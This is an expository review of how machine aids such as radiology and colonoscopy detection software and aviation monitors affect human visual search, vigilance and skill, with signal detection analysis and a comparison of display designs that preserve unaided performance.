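# Human perceptual skill under machine assistance, and interface designs that preserve it

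## How people find targets in images and how machines assist them

In machine-assisted visual search, a person looks for rare or subtle targets with the help of software or instruments that mark or read images or raise alerts. Radiologists read mammograms on which software has circled suspicious spots. Doctors performing colonoscopies watch a live video in which boxes appear around possible polyps. Baggage screeners, pilots, drivers and people who navigate by satellite use similar aids. All of them depend on perceptual skill, the trained ability to find and recognise meaningful features in what they see. People have long worried that the aids weaken this skill.

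Testing that worry requires measuring how well the same person performs with the machine's output (aided performance) and without it (unaided performance). Both measurements matter because a person may come to find more targets with the machine on but fewer with it off.

### What a trained observer does

A radiologist learns something from an X-ray before moving their eyes. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short a time to look around, and the radiologists still classified about 70% correctly, as Wu and Wolfe (2019) recount in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In later experiments, radiologists who saw a mammogram for a brief flash could tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance, but did no better than guessing when asked to mark the abnormality. They even beat chance on images of the healthy breast opposite a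 cancerous one, where there was no lesion to see, because they were responding to something in the overall texture of the tissue.

The first impression can also guide where people look. Radiologists in one experiment looked directly at two-thirds of cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022).

After forming a first impression, the observer searches the image. The eyes move about four times a second, and at each stop the observer can use only a small region around the point of gaze. For faint lung nodules, Kundel's group put the radius of that region at 3.5 degrees of visual angle, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. Experts search only part of the image. In one study of lung CT scans that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, but that portion included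 75% of the nodules. Looking at less of the image is one of the clearer signs of growing expertise, so a machine that directs an expert to a skipped region may be correcting an oversight or prompting an unnecessary look.

People are also bad at reporting where they have looked. In another experiment from the same review, volunteers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. A doctor who says they still check everything while using the software is therefore giving only weak evidence that they do.

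Then the observer has to recognise what they are looking at and decide whether to report it. Observers can look at something without noticing it. When researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, although they looked at it for about a third of a second on average.

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye tracking to sort missed lung nodules by the stage at which the observer failed. In a search miss, the observer never looks at the target. In a recognition miss, they look at it briefly and move on. In a decision miss, they look at it for a long time, or return to it several times, but still dismiss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that a look counted if it fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, and that a threshold of 600 milliseconds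 separated recognition misses from decision misses. About 30% of misses were search misses, 25% were recognition misses and 45% were decision misses, so the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report.

The 600-millisecond boundary is rough because different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may misclassify some misses, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021) points out. The proportion of each type of error also varies with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) describes a virtual flight through a 3D model of the colon in which there were almost no search misses and most errors were failures of recognition. The three-way division is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but percentages from one task are a poor guide to another.

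*Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) divides misses differently, into random and repeatable ones. Participants saw the same search display twice. If someone misses 20% of targets each time and the misses are random, they will miss only 4% both times (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses depend entirely on the combination of person and image, they will miss the same 20% both times. With clearly visible letters the misses were essentially random, and with harder displays they were a mixture. Looking again helps with random misses, but catching repeatable ones takes a different observer or a machine with different weaknesses.

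A machine's mark can draw a person's eyes to a target they would have skipped, or keep them on one they would have left too soon. In a decision miss, the person has already looked at the target and rejected it, so the mark has to change their mind.

### Telling lost ability from a stricter standard

An observer can report a real target (a hit) or miss it, and can pass a target-free case or report a target in it (a false alarm). Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real targets detected. Specificity is the share of target-free cases passed, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

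Neither sensitivity nor specificity alone measures how well someone detects targets. An observer who reports a target in every image has perfect sensitivity but no skill. Signal detection theory deals with this by assuming that every image produces some strength of evidence in the observer's mind. Images with targets produce stronger evidence on average than images without them, but the strength varies within each group, and the two distributions overlap. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

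Two numbers then describe performance. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a target, measured from the point midway between the averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

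d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means the observer leans towards "no". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading. Psychologists also often call d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical term.)

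Take an observer with hits of 80% and false alarms of 10%. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and c is 0.22. Now let hits fall to 70%. If false alarms have meanwhile fallen to about 5.5%, the z values are 0.52 and −1.60, and d′ is still 2.12. Only c has moved, to 0.54. This observer can tell targets from non-targets exactly as well as before and simply wants more evidence before saying so. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have dropped to 1.81, and there would be a real loss to explain. **Fewer finds need not mean lost ability.**

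When targets are rare, the stricter standard avoids many false alarms for each additional miss. In 1,000 cases of which ten contain a target, the first standard produces eight correct detections and 99 false alarms, and the stricter one produces seven detections and about 54 false alarms. Whether avoiding about 45 false alarms justifies one more missed target depends on how much harm a miss does, and a clinic might reasonably choose either standard.

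People have mistaken changes in criterion for changes in sensitivity before. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the radiologists disagreed partly because they were using different criteria. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes. Percentage correct doesn't separate sensitivity from criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares two imaginary people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2.0.

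The calculation separates ability from criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot check from yes-or-no answers alone. If they also collect confidence ratings, they can compare the widths and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate across many criteria. The area under that curve is a more robust measure. A small study can also produce a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, for which z has no finite value, so researchers have to apply a correction.

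A more basic problem is that the formulas need a false-alarm rate, which many workplaces never record. In colonoscopy, for example, the standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. ADR does not measure false alarms. If it drops after doctors have worked with AI, the cause could be weaker discriminability, a stricter criterion, less thorough searching or a run of healthier patients, and ADR alone is not enough to tell which.

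### What the machine does

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that marks suspicious places in an image or video for a person to judge. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, puts CADe in a different device class from software that estimates how likely a finding is to be disease and software that sorts patients by urgency, as an FDA guidance document explains. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), how well a person performs with CADe can depend on when the marks appear, their size and shape, how many there are, and what the user knows about the abnormalities the software can mark.

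Timing is probably the most important of these for skill. In concurrent reading the machine's output is visible from the start, whereas in unaided-first reading the person records a judgement before seeing it. A concurrent mark can spare the reader a search, but the reader never learns what they would have noticed without it.

A machine can also act as a second reader. Some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations in which software replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first, and a human second reader saw only the disagreements. This removed up to 87% of second human readings while maintaining screening performance, but it would also take away a large part of radiologists' practice at reading mammograms. Another arrangement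 was tested in routine screening. Both radiologists read as usual, and the software then flagged cases they had cleared, which went to an arbitrator. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women and left the radiologists' reading practice intact.

Sorting cases by risk may only reorder the queue. In one hospital deployment that the same review cites, moving scans with suspected lung clots to the front cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for the scans that did show clots. But the machine may also clear apparently normal cases so that people never see them, which changes what people practise on much more than reordering does.

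The remaining role is live alerts, such as a warning tone in a cockpit, a light on a dashboard, or a box on a colonoscopy video. Because the scene keeps moving, the observer rarely has time to examine it unaided first. The observer also learns to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no target is present, which can lead to missed targets when the machine fails to detect them.

### Four kinds of harm

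People who use these systems can develop four different problems, and each needs its own test. Critics often call all of them "deskilling."

| Term | Meaning | When it appears | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A lasting decline in unaided performance caused by working with a machine | After a period of use, with the machine off | Measure the same people unaided before and after, alongside others who worked without the machine |
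| Never-skilling | Failure to acquire a skill because the machine did the work during training | When a learner first has to work alone | Train one group with the machine and one without, then test both unaided |
| Automation complacency | Checking the machine or the raw information too little because the machine is usually right | With the machine on, after a run of good outputs | Record how often people check, and compare that with how often the task calls for it |
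| Automation bias | Following a wrong output, or missing something because the machine did not flag it | With the machine on, in the cases it gets wrong | Plant wrong outputs, and compare the answers with unaided answers to the same cases |

Parasuraman and Riley, in an influential account of how people misuse automation, trace both failures of monitoring and biased decisions to overreliance. In practice, either can occur without the other. A complacent observer makes no errors if the machine is right all day, so counting errors will not expose the complacency. Automation bias can also affect someone who checks the image carefully, sees the target, and then defers to the machine's reading.

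Switching the machine off distinguishes these two from deskilling. If performance returns at once to its old level, the person has kept the skill. This test can mislead when an observer has grown used to the machine catching doubtful targets and now needs stronger evidence before reporting them. Unaided, this person finds fewer targets, so a count of finds would suggest deskilling, but d′ would be unchanged and a reminder might be enough to correct this.

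Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, make the same distinction between losing a skill and never gaining it, and call the second "upskilling inhibition". A before-and-after comparison cannot detect upskilling inhibition, since a trainee has no earlier skill level to fall from. Their systematic search found 22 articles on AI and deskilling in medicine, which were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They judged conclusive evidence to be limited, which is fair, since much of the alarm preceded measurements of deskilling.

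### Bainbridge's argument

Much of that alarm goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators in process plants, with examples from flight decks. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

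Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation is unusual, which requires more skill than average. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may therefore need the most spending on human training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible.

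The logic is strong, but Bainbridge argued mostly from reasoning and scattered studies, and by manual skill she meant adjusting controls by the right amount at the right time. Her argument applies better to some kinds of assisted image reading than to others. A radiologist who sees the software's marks while reading still looks at every image, so the practice changes but doesn't disappear. The argument applies most closely to a system that clears the easy normal cases and passes on only the doubtful ones. Its users still make the hardest judgements, but they no longer see the ordinary images every day that taught them what normal looks like.

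## How machine marks change where people look

A box or arrow on an image draws a radiologist's eyes to one place and tends to hold them there, which makes the radiologist more likely to report a target at that spot. The radiologist may then search the rest of the image less. Designers want all of these effects except the reduced search, which is hard to judge from eye movements alone because someone who looks at less of an image may be careless or, like many experts, good at the task. To tell which, an experimenter has to track gaze and also count missed targets, especially those the machine failed to mark.

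### What a box does to the eyes

A bright outline is usually the most conspicuous thing on a grey X-ray, and people find it hard to disregard. Before searching mammograms, some participants in an experiment from *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* received a strong warning about relying on the computer's marks. They made fewer errors on wrongly marked images than participants told to use the marks, and the improvement was mostly in d′ rather than in the response criterion. But the wrong marks still influenced them somewhat.

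Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes on the X-rays to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without a box, and for 1.3 seconds longer. All three reported more of these nodules with the boxes, and the one who improved most went from reporting 63.5% of them to 85.4%.

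Marks don't always lead people to look at the target sooner. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with a commercial AI system. With the system, the radiologists looked at the cancerous region for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but reached it no sooner, probably because the marks were optional. They tended to look over more of the breast before switching the marks on, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade-press account of the study.

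Looking longer at a marked area may help readers more than looking at it sooner. Kundel's radiologists had already looked at most of the nodules they missed, and a mark gives the reader a reason to look again. But Gommers and colleagues found no significant change in search, recognition or decision misses, so it isn't clear at which stage their system helped.

### Missing what the machine missed

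*When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports an early test of whether marks harm the rest of the search. The researchers tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they searched for a target hidden in visual noise. For some participants, a simulated aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be, and overall performance improved. But participants missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets with no aid, and they examined less of the image.

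In the second experiment, the marks indicated what an item was, not where to look. Participants again examined less of the image, but they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. Narrower gaze came with more misses in only one of the two experiments, which is a good reason to distrust gaze measurements on their own.

Half of the displays in that early work contained a target, whereas cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, therefore varied how often a target appeared. Observers looked for a letter T among Ls, again while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Marks that appeared automatically made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, and this effect was larger when only 10% of displays contained a target.

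Even without machine assistance, people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory experiment in which observers missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50%, 16% when it was 10% and 30% when it was 1%. This seems to happen because people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting a target.

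The absence of a mark probably strengthens both tendencies, as the proportions in Kunar's experiments suggest. In each condition, students read 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. The aid marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 normal images and left 675 unmarked. Of the 695 unmarked images, only 20 (2.9%) contained a cancer. With the same aid and a prevalence of 50%, 21% of unmarked images would contain one. **Skipping whatever the machine has not marked therefore seems safer when the target is rarer.** This shortcut is easy to learn because it is harmless for most images.

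A correct mark might also cause misses by giving the reader a first find. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that a person who finds one abnormality is more likely to miss a second one in the same image. They called this satisfaction of search, on the theory that the reader feels satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* uses a more neutral name because people often keep searching and still miss the second target. The first find may lead them to look for more of the same kind, or keeping it in mind may use up some of the attention they need for the search.

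A machine that marks the first target almost at once could make people more likely to miss a second one, or less likely if it marks the second one too. Kunar's experiments and those of Matsumoto and colleagues had at most one target in each image, so they cannot show which happens.

### Trained readers and current software

Laboratory volunteers have little practice, so their results may overstate how much marks affect professionals. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tested 21 endoscopy staff, ten of them novices, with a commercial CADe system for colonoscopy. Each participant watched 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes and once without. Seventeen videos contained a single polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms from the software. Participants pressed a button when they saw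 a polyp.

The software detected polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds, much faster than the people did. But the boxes did not make the people faster, perhaps because they had to stop and judge every box. Their median reaction time was 2.97 seconds without boxes and 2.90 seconds with them. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way. With boxes, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

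The boxes reduced eye movement too. In the 17 participants with usable recordings, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 centimetres, about 6.5%. In the videos without polyps, it fell by about 11%. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear, and they warn of overreliance and deskilling.

The data do not fully support that warning. Participants found almost every polyp in both conditions, so a decline would have been hard to detect, and the researchers did not report separate results for polyps that the software missed. They also did not test whether participants performed worse unaided after using the system.

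Shorter eye travel might be a good sign. Participants watched the same videos in both conditions, so eyes that covered less distance probably moved more slowly on average. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, links slow eye movements to finding more adenomas, including advanced ones. A doctor can miss a small growth if their eyes jump across it. But we can't tell from distance alone whether a doctor slowed down to inspect the tissue or stopped checking the edges of the screen.

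Four of the five polyps that took the software longest to detect were also among the five that took unaided participants longest. If people and software are slow to detect the same polyps, the software will catch fewer of the polyps people miss than its average performance suggests.

Watching a video also leaves out part of the doctor's job, which is steering the camera. A doctor who relies on boxes might steer differently as well as look differently. Radboud University Medical Center has completed a study of this question, in which endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during real colonoscopies on 52 patients. The study's registry entry, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, gives no results.

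Mammography is a clearer case of people searching less of an image but performing better. In an experiment by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists looked directly at 11.1% of the breast area when unaided and 9.5% with AI. The average area under the curve of hits against false alarms rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Overall reading time barely changed, but the radiologists spent less of it on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium or high. They seem to have redirected their effort well on average. But the AI got most of the cancers right, so the average could hide worse detection of the few it missed.

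Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked for that loss. Ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

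Their eye movements changed much less. On the cancers that the AI missed, the rate of fixations (pauses in eye movement) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. The length of each fixation also fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news article on the later journal paper, gives this second drop for the cancers that the AI missed, but Taib and colleagues' conference abstract gives it for normal images with false marks.

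Either way, a 6% drop in fixation rate is small compared with a loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have skipped the exact spot where the cancer was, which an average over the whole image would not show. More probably, many of them looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. The readers also raised fewer false alarms on normal images that the AI had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Together, the drops in detections and false alarms suggest that the change came at least partly from readers using a stricter criterion for reporting cancer.

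Matsumoto and colleagues, by contrast, found that their three radiologists looked at more of the lungs when boxes were on the screen. Coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points on correctly marked X-rays, and each reading took 4.9 seconds longer. The researchers describe this as finding the target fast and then verifying thoroughly.

The order of the sessions could explain why the three radiologists read faster and covered less of the X-rays without boxes. All three read the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so by the second session they knew the task and perhaps some of the images. Troya and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which condition came first.

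The three radiologists also responded very differently to the boxes. One found eight of 12 unmarked nodules in the session without boxes, but only two of the same 12 when boxes appeared on other X-rays. The other two did slightly better on unmarked nodules in the session with boxes. Twelve nodules and three radiologists are too few to make the average reliable, but a group average could easily hide a drop as large as the first radiologist's.

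AI can change where a reader looks without marking the image. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers reported on bedside chest X-rays using free text, a structured form, or a structured form that AI had already filled in. Both structured forms narrowed where readers looked, especially among novices. More experienced readers became faster but examined the X-ray much as before. Some of the narrowing that people blame on AI may therefore come from the structured form.

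### Which displays leave the search intact

Researchers have mostly compared one kind of mark with no mark, so it is hard to rank the kinds. Troya and colleagues used boxes, for example, while Taib and colleagues tested outlines with a suspicion score. The difference in their results could come from the shape of the marks, the images, the task or the share of targets that the machine missed.

Heatmaps colour the regions that influenced the AI's answer. They might spread attention over a wider area than a box does, or they might draw the eyes just as strongly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when a heatmap accompanied it, but that result concerns their decisions, not where they looked.

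The evidence is better on when marks should appear. Drew and colleagues tested an aid that showed its recommendation for a part of the display only when the observer clicked there. With this aid, people missed no more unmarked targets than with no aid, even when targets were rare. Observers have to choose where to click before they see a mark, so marks cannot draw their eyes at the start.

But Drew and colleagues compared each aid only with no aid, not with the other aid. An earlier experiment by Hupse and colleagues, which Kunar describes, compared the two directly. Readers detected breast masses better when they requested the marks than when the marks appeared automatically. A high proportion of the images showed cancer, and readers saw some images more than once, so the result may not apply to screening.

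Kunar ran two experiments at a prevalence of 10%, each with 20 students who had no training in mammography. The first compared showing the marks at once with letting students ask for them after looking at the image. Students asked on only 34% of trials. A reader who rarely asks gets plenty of unaided practice but little help, and one who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

In the second experiment, the marks always appeared after the students had searched the image once. The students missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. This is the best evidence here for delaying the marks, because the same people used both displays on the same task. Kunar did not track eye movements, so the experiment does not show whether the delay changed where the students looked.

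The cancers were also easier to recognise than in real mammography. Kunar pasted four different cancers into normal mammograms and made sure each was clearly visible once someone looked at it. The task therefore tests whether people search far enough, but is less informative about the difficult judgements that cause many misses in radiology.

Delaying the marks has a drawback if people know they are coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), using non-experts and a search task that imitated breast screening. According to Kunar, the eye-tracking data showed that people covered less of the image in their first search when marks would follow than when there was no aid. This is consistent with Kunar's own result, because people may search less thoroughly before delayed marks than they would alone and still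 do better than people who see the marks immediately.

| Display | Who tested it, and on whom | Effect on gaze | Effect on missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes from the start | Troya and colleagues, endoscopy staff | Less eye travel | No change in polyps found |
| Boxes from the start | Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists | More of the lungs covered | Fewer misses where marked; mixed where unmarked |
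| Outlines with scores | Taib and colleagues, screening readers | Slightly fewer fixations | Many more misses of unmarked cancers |
| Optional marks with scores | Gommers and colleagues, screening radiologists | Less of the breast covered | No significant change |
| Marks on request | Drew and colleagues, observers in a letter search | No separate figure | No extra misses of unmarked targets |
| Marks after a first search | Kunar, students | Not measured | Fewer misses than with immediate marks |
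| Marks after a first search | Du-Crow and colleagues, non-experts | Less covered before the marks appear | No separate figure |

### Displays that follow the eyes

An eye tracker could show people which parts of an image they have not yet looked at. This might help because people remember their own searches so poorly that they often recheck items.

In the laboratory study *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, showing searchers which areas they had already looked at did not improve their performance. One possible reason is that people can look at a target without recognising it, and a display that marks every area they have looked at as covered would then steer them away from it. Another is that the feedback gives them one more thing to look at.

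A more directive version has worked in colonoscopy, where researchers had a better idea of which areas doctors neglect. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, describes one in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during two minutes of a procedure. Those who looked more at the outer parts of the view tended to have higher polyp detection rates. This correlation could arise because good endoscopists look at the edges, even if looking there doesn't improve detection.

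*Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial at four institutions in Japan that tested whether changing where doctors look changes the result. A system divided the screen into a grid of 25 segments and played a high tone when the doctor looked at any of the 16 outer ones and a low warning tone otherwise. In the control group, the tone stayed the same wherever the doctor looked. Eighteen endoscopists, some expert and some not, examined 400 patients.

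Doctors guided by the tones looked at the outer segments 33.7% of the time, against 25.8% without guidance. Their adenoma detection rate was 53.3%, against 39.2% in the control group, and the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.95 to 1.34. They spent about the same time looking, 8.4 minutes against 8. Only doctors who had initially looked at the outer segments less than 26% of the time improved, which fits the idea that the tones corrected a habit of neglecting those segments.

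The doctors in the trial knew when they had guidance, which could have made them more careful in general. The number of advanced adenomas they found did not rise, nor did the number of growths of 10 millimetres or larger, so the extra finds may matter less to patients than the rise in ADR suggests. All of the doctors already had an ADR of at least 25%, so the trial left out those who might need the most help.

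But the tones prompted a wider search without pointing at any growths, so the doctor still had to find and recognise them. It is less certain whether the wider search becomes a habit. The researchers randomised patients, not doctors, so the same doctors presumably worked both with and without the tones. If so, their low rate of looking at the edges in the control group suggests that little of the habit carried over when they worked without the tones.

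## Why attention falls when a machine is usually right

Someone who knows that a machine is usually right has less reason to keep looking for what it missed. Researchers often call the result a loss of vigilance, a term that covers three processes with different causes. Attention can decline over a long watch, with or without a machine. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested and unhurried. And people with other work to do may stop checking a machine they have come to rely on. A rest break might reverse the first process without affecting the other two.

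### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also dropped after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how it still shapes working rules. British guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules give baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

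Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories. Medline lists 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies of people doing their real jobs, with mixed results. Their own study was much larger, using time stamps from the English breast-screening programme to track 360 readers as they examined mammograms from more than a million women.

The readers detected the same share of cancers late in a run of 200 cases as early in it. For most of them, such a run meant more than two hours without a 20-minute break. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Their d′ did not change appreciably, but their criterion became stricter. The drop in recalls also appeared when two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders, so it didn't come from easier cases at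 the end of the list.

An earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small drop in detection. Over the first 100 cases in a run, cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. That is 50 fewer false alarms for every one fewer cancer detected, which looks more like a stricter standard for flagging cases than failing attention, although the study had no data on the cancers that radiologists missed.

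Mammography probably differs from Mackworth's clock because the readers control the timing. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is done with it, whereas the clock hand moved on whether or not anyone had noticed it jump. The English readers also chose when to rest. In a study of 22 baggage screeners who controlled their own pace, detection declined over time mainly when bags arrived at a high rate.

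People who supervise automation are often closer to Mackworth's observers, because they don't control when a fault or hazard appears, and it may pass before they notice it. Colonoscopy falls in between, because the doctor steers the camera and can go back, but a polyp may be in view for only a moment.

### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage X-rays, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only one in 100 did, which are the miss rates Kunar cites.

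The volunteers tended to answer a little faster after each correct "no" and to slow down after a mistake. When targets are rare, mistakes are rare too, so searchers keep speeding up until they stop looking before they would usually have found a target. Some misses may also be slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a paper on remedies for rare-target misses, attributes part of the effect in some tasks to people getting into the habit of answering "no". People catch some of these errors when they can take back their last answer.

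Professionals are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported anything odd. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing it was a test.

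The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where prevalence was 50%. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The test mammograms came with marks from detection software, which evidently did not remove the effect of prevalence.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to a change of criterion. The false-alarm rate did fall, from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, but calculated d′ also fell, from about 1.79 to 1.37. If a stricter criterion explained all the extra misses, false alarms would have fallen to about 10%. With only 50 normal cases, chance could account for much of this difference. If the difference is real, though, the clinic readers were also getting less information from each image, as they would if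 they stopped searching sooner.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The six readers in the test knew they were being tested, because clinic staff would notice if the cancer rate were raised to 50%. This may have made them search with unusual care, though people might also try harder with real patients than in a test, which would have worked against the result.

People don't always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which neither experts nor novices did so when looking for lesions, probably because the task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind. People who stop searching early are still likely to find an obvious target.

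The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener who seems good at finding knives and guns could therefore still be poor at finding an unusual bomb.

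As a detection machine improves, the targets it leaves for a person to find become rarer. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 bags contain a weapon, and a machine removes nine of those ten before a person checks the rest. About one in 1,000 of the remaining bags then contains a weapon. If the machine catches 99% of weapons instead, the rate falls to about one in 10,000. When weapons are this rare, the person may miss most of them without being tired, lazy or too trusting.

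### Relying on a steady machine

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people work with automation, wanted to know whether pilots stop monitoring a system that runs on its own. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

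For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high (about 88%) or low (about 56%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine had a changing rate.

The routine's reliability affected how well participants detected failures only when they had other work to do while monitoring the gauges. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so they were able to see the failures. The length of the watch does not explain the difference either, because both groups watched for equally long.

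The paper's title attributes the result to "complacency", but trust in a reliable machine can't fully explain it, because some of the constant routines missed nearly half of the malfunctions. People may settle into a habit when the machine's behaviour never changes, whereas seeing it get worse every so often may remind them to look.

The experiment doesn't show how far this applies to single-task work such as mammography. A radiologist reading images has no second task, such as managing fuel, but does have a list of images to finish, so time spent on one image is unavailable for the others.

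### When looking less is reasonable

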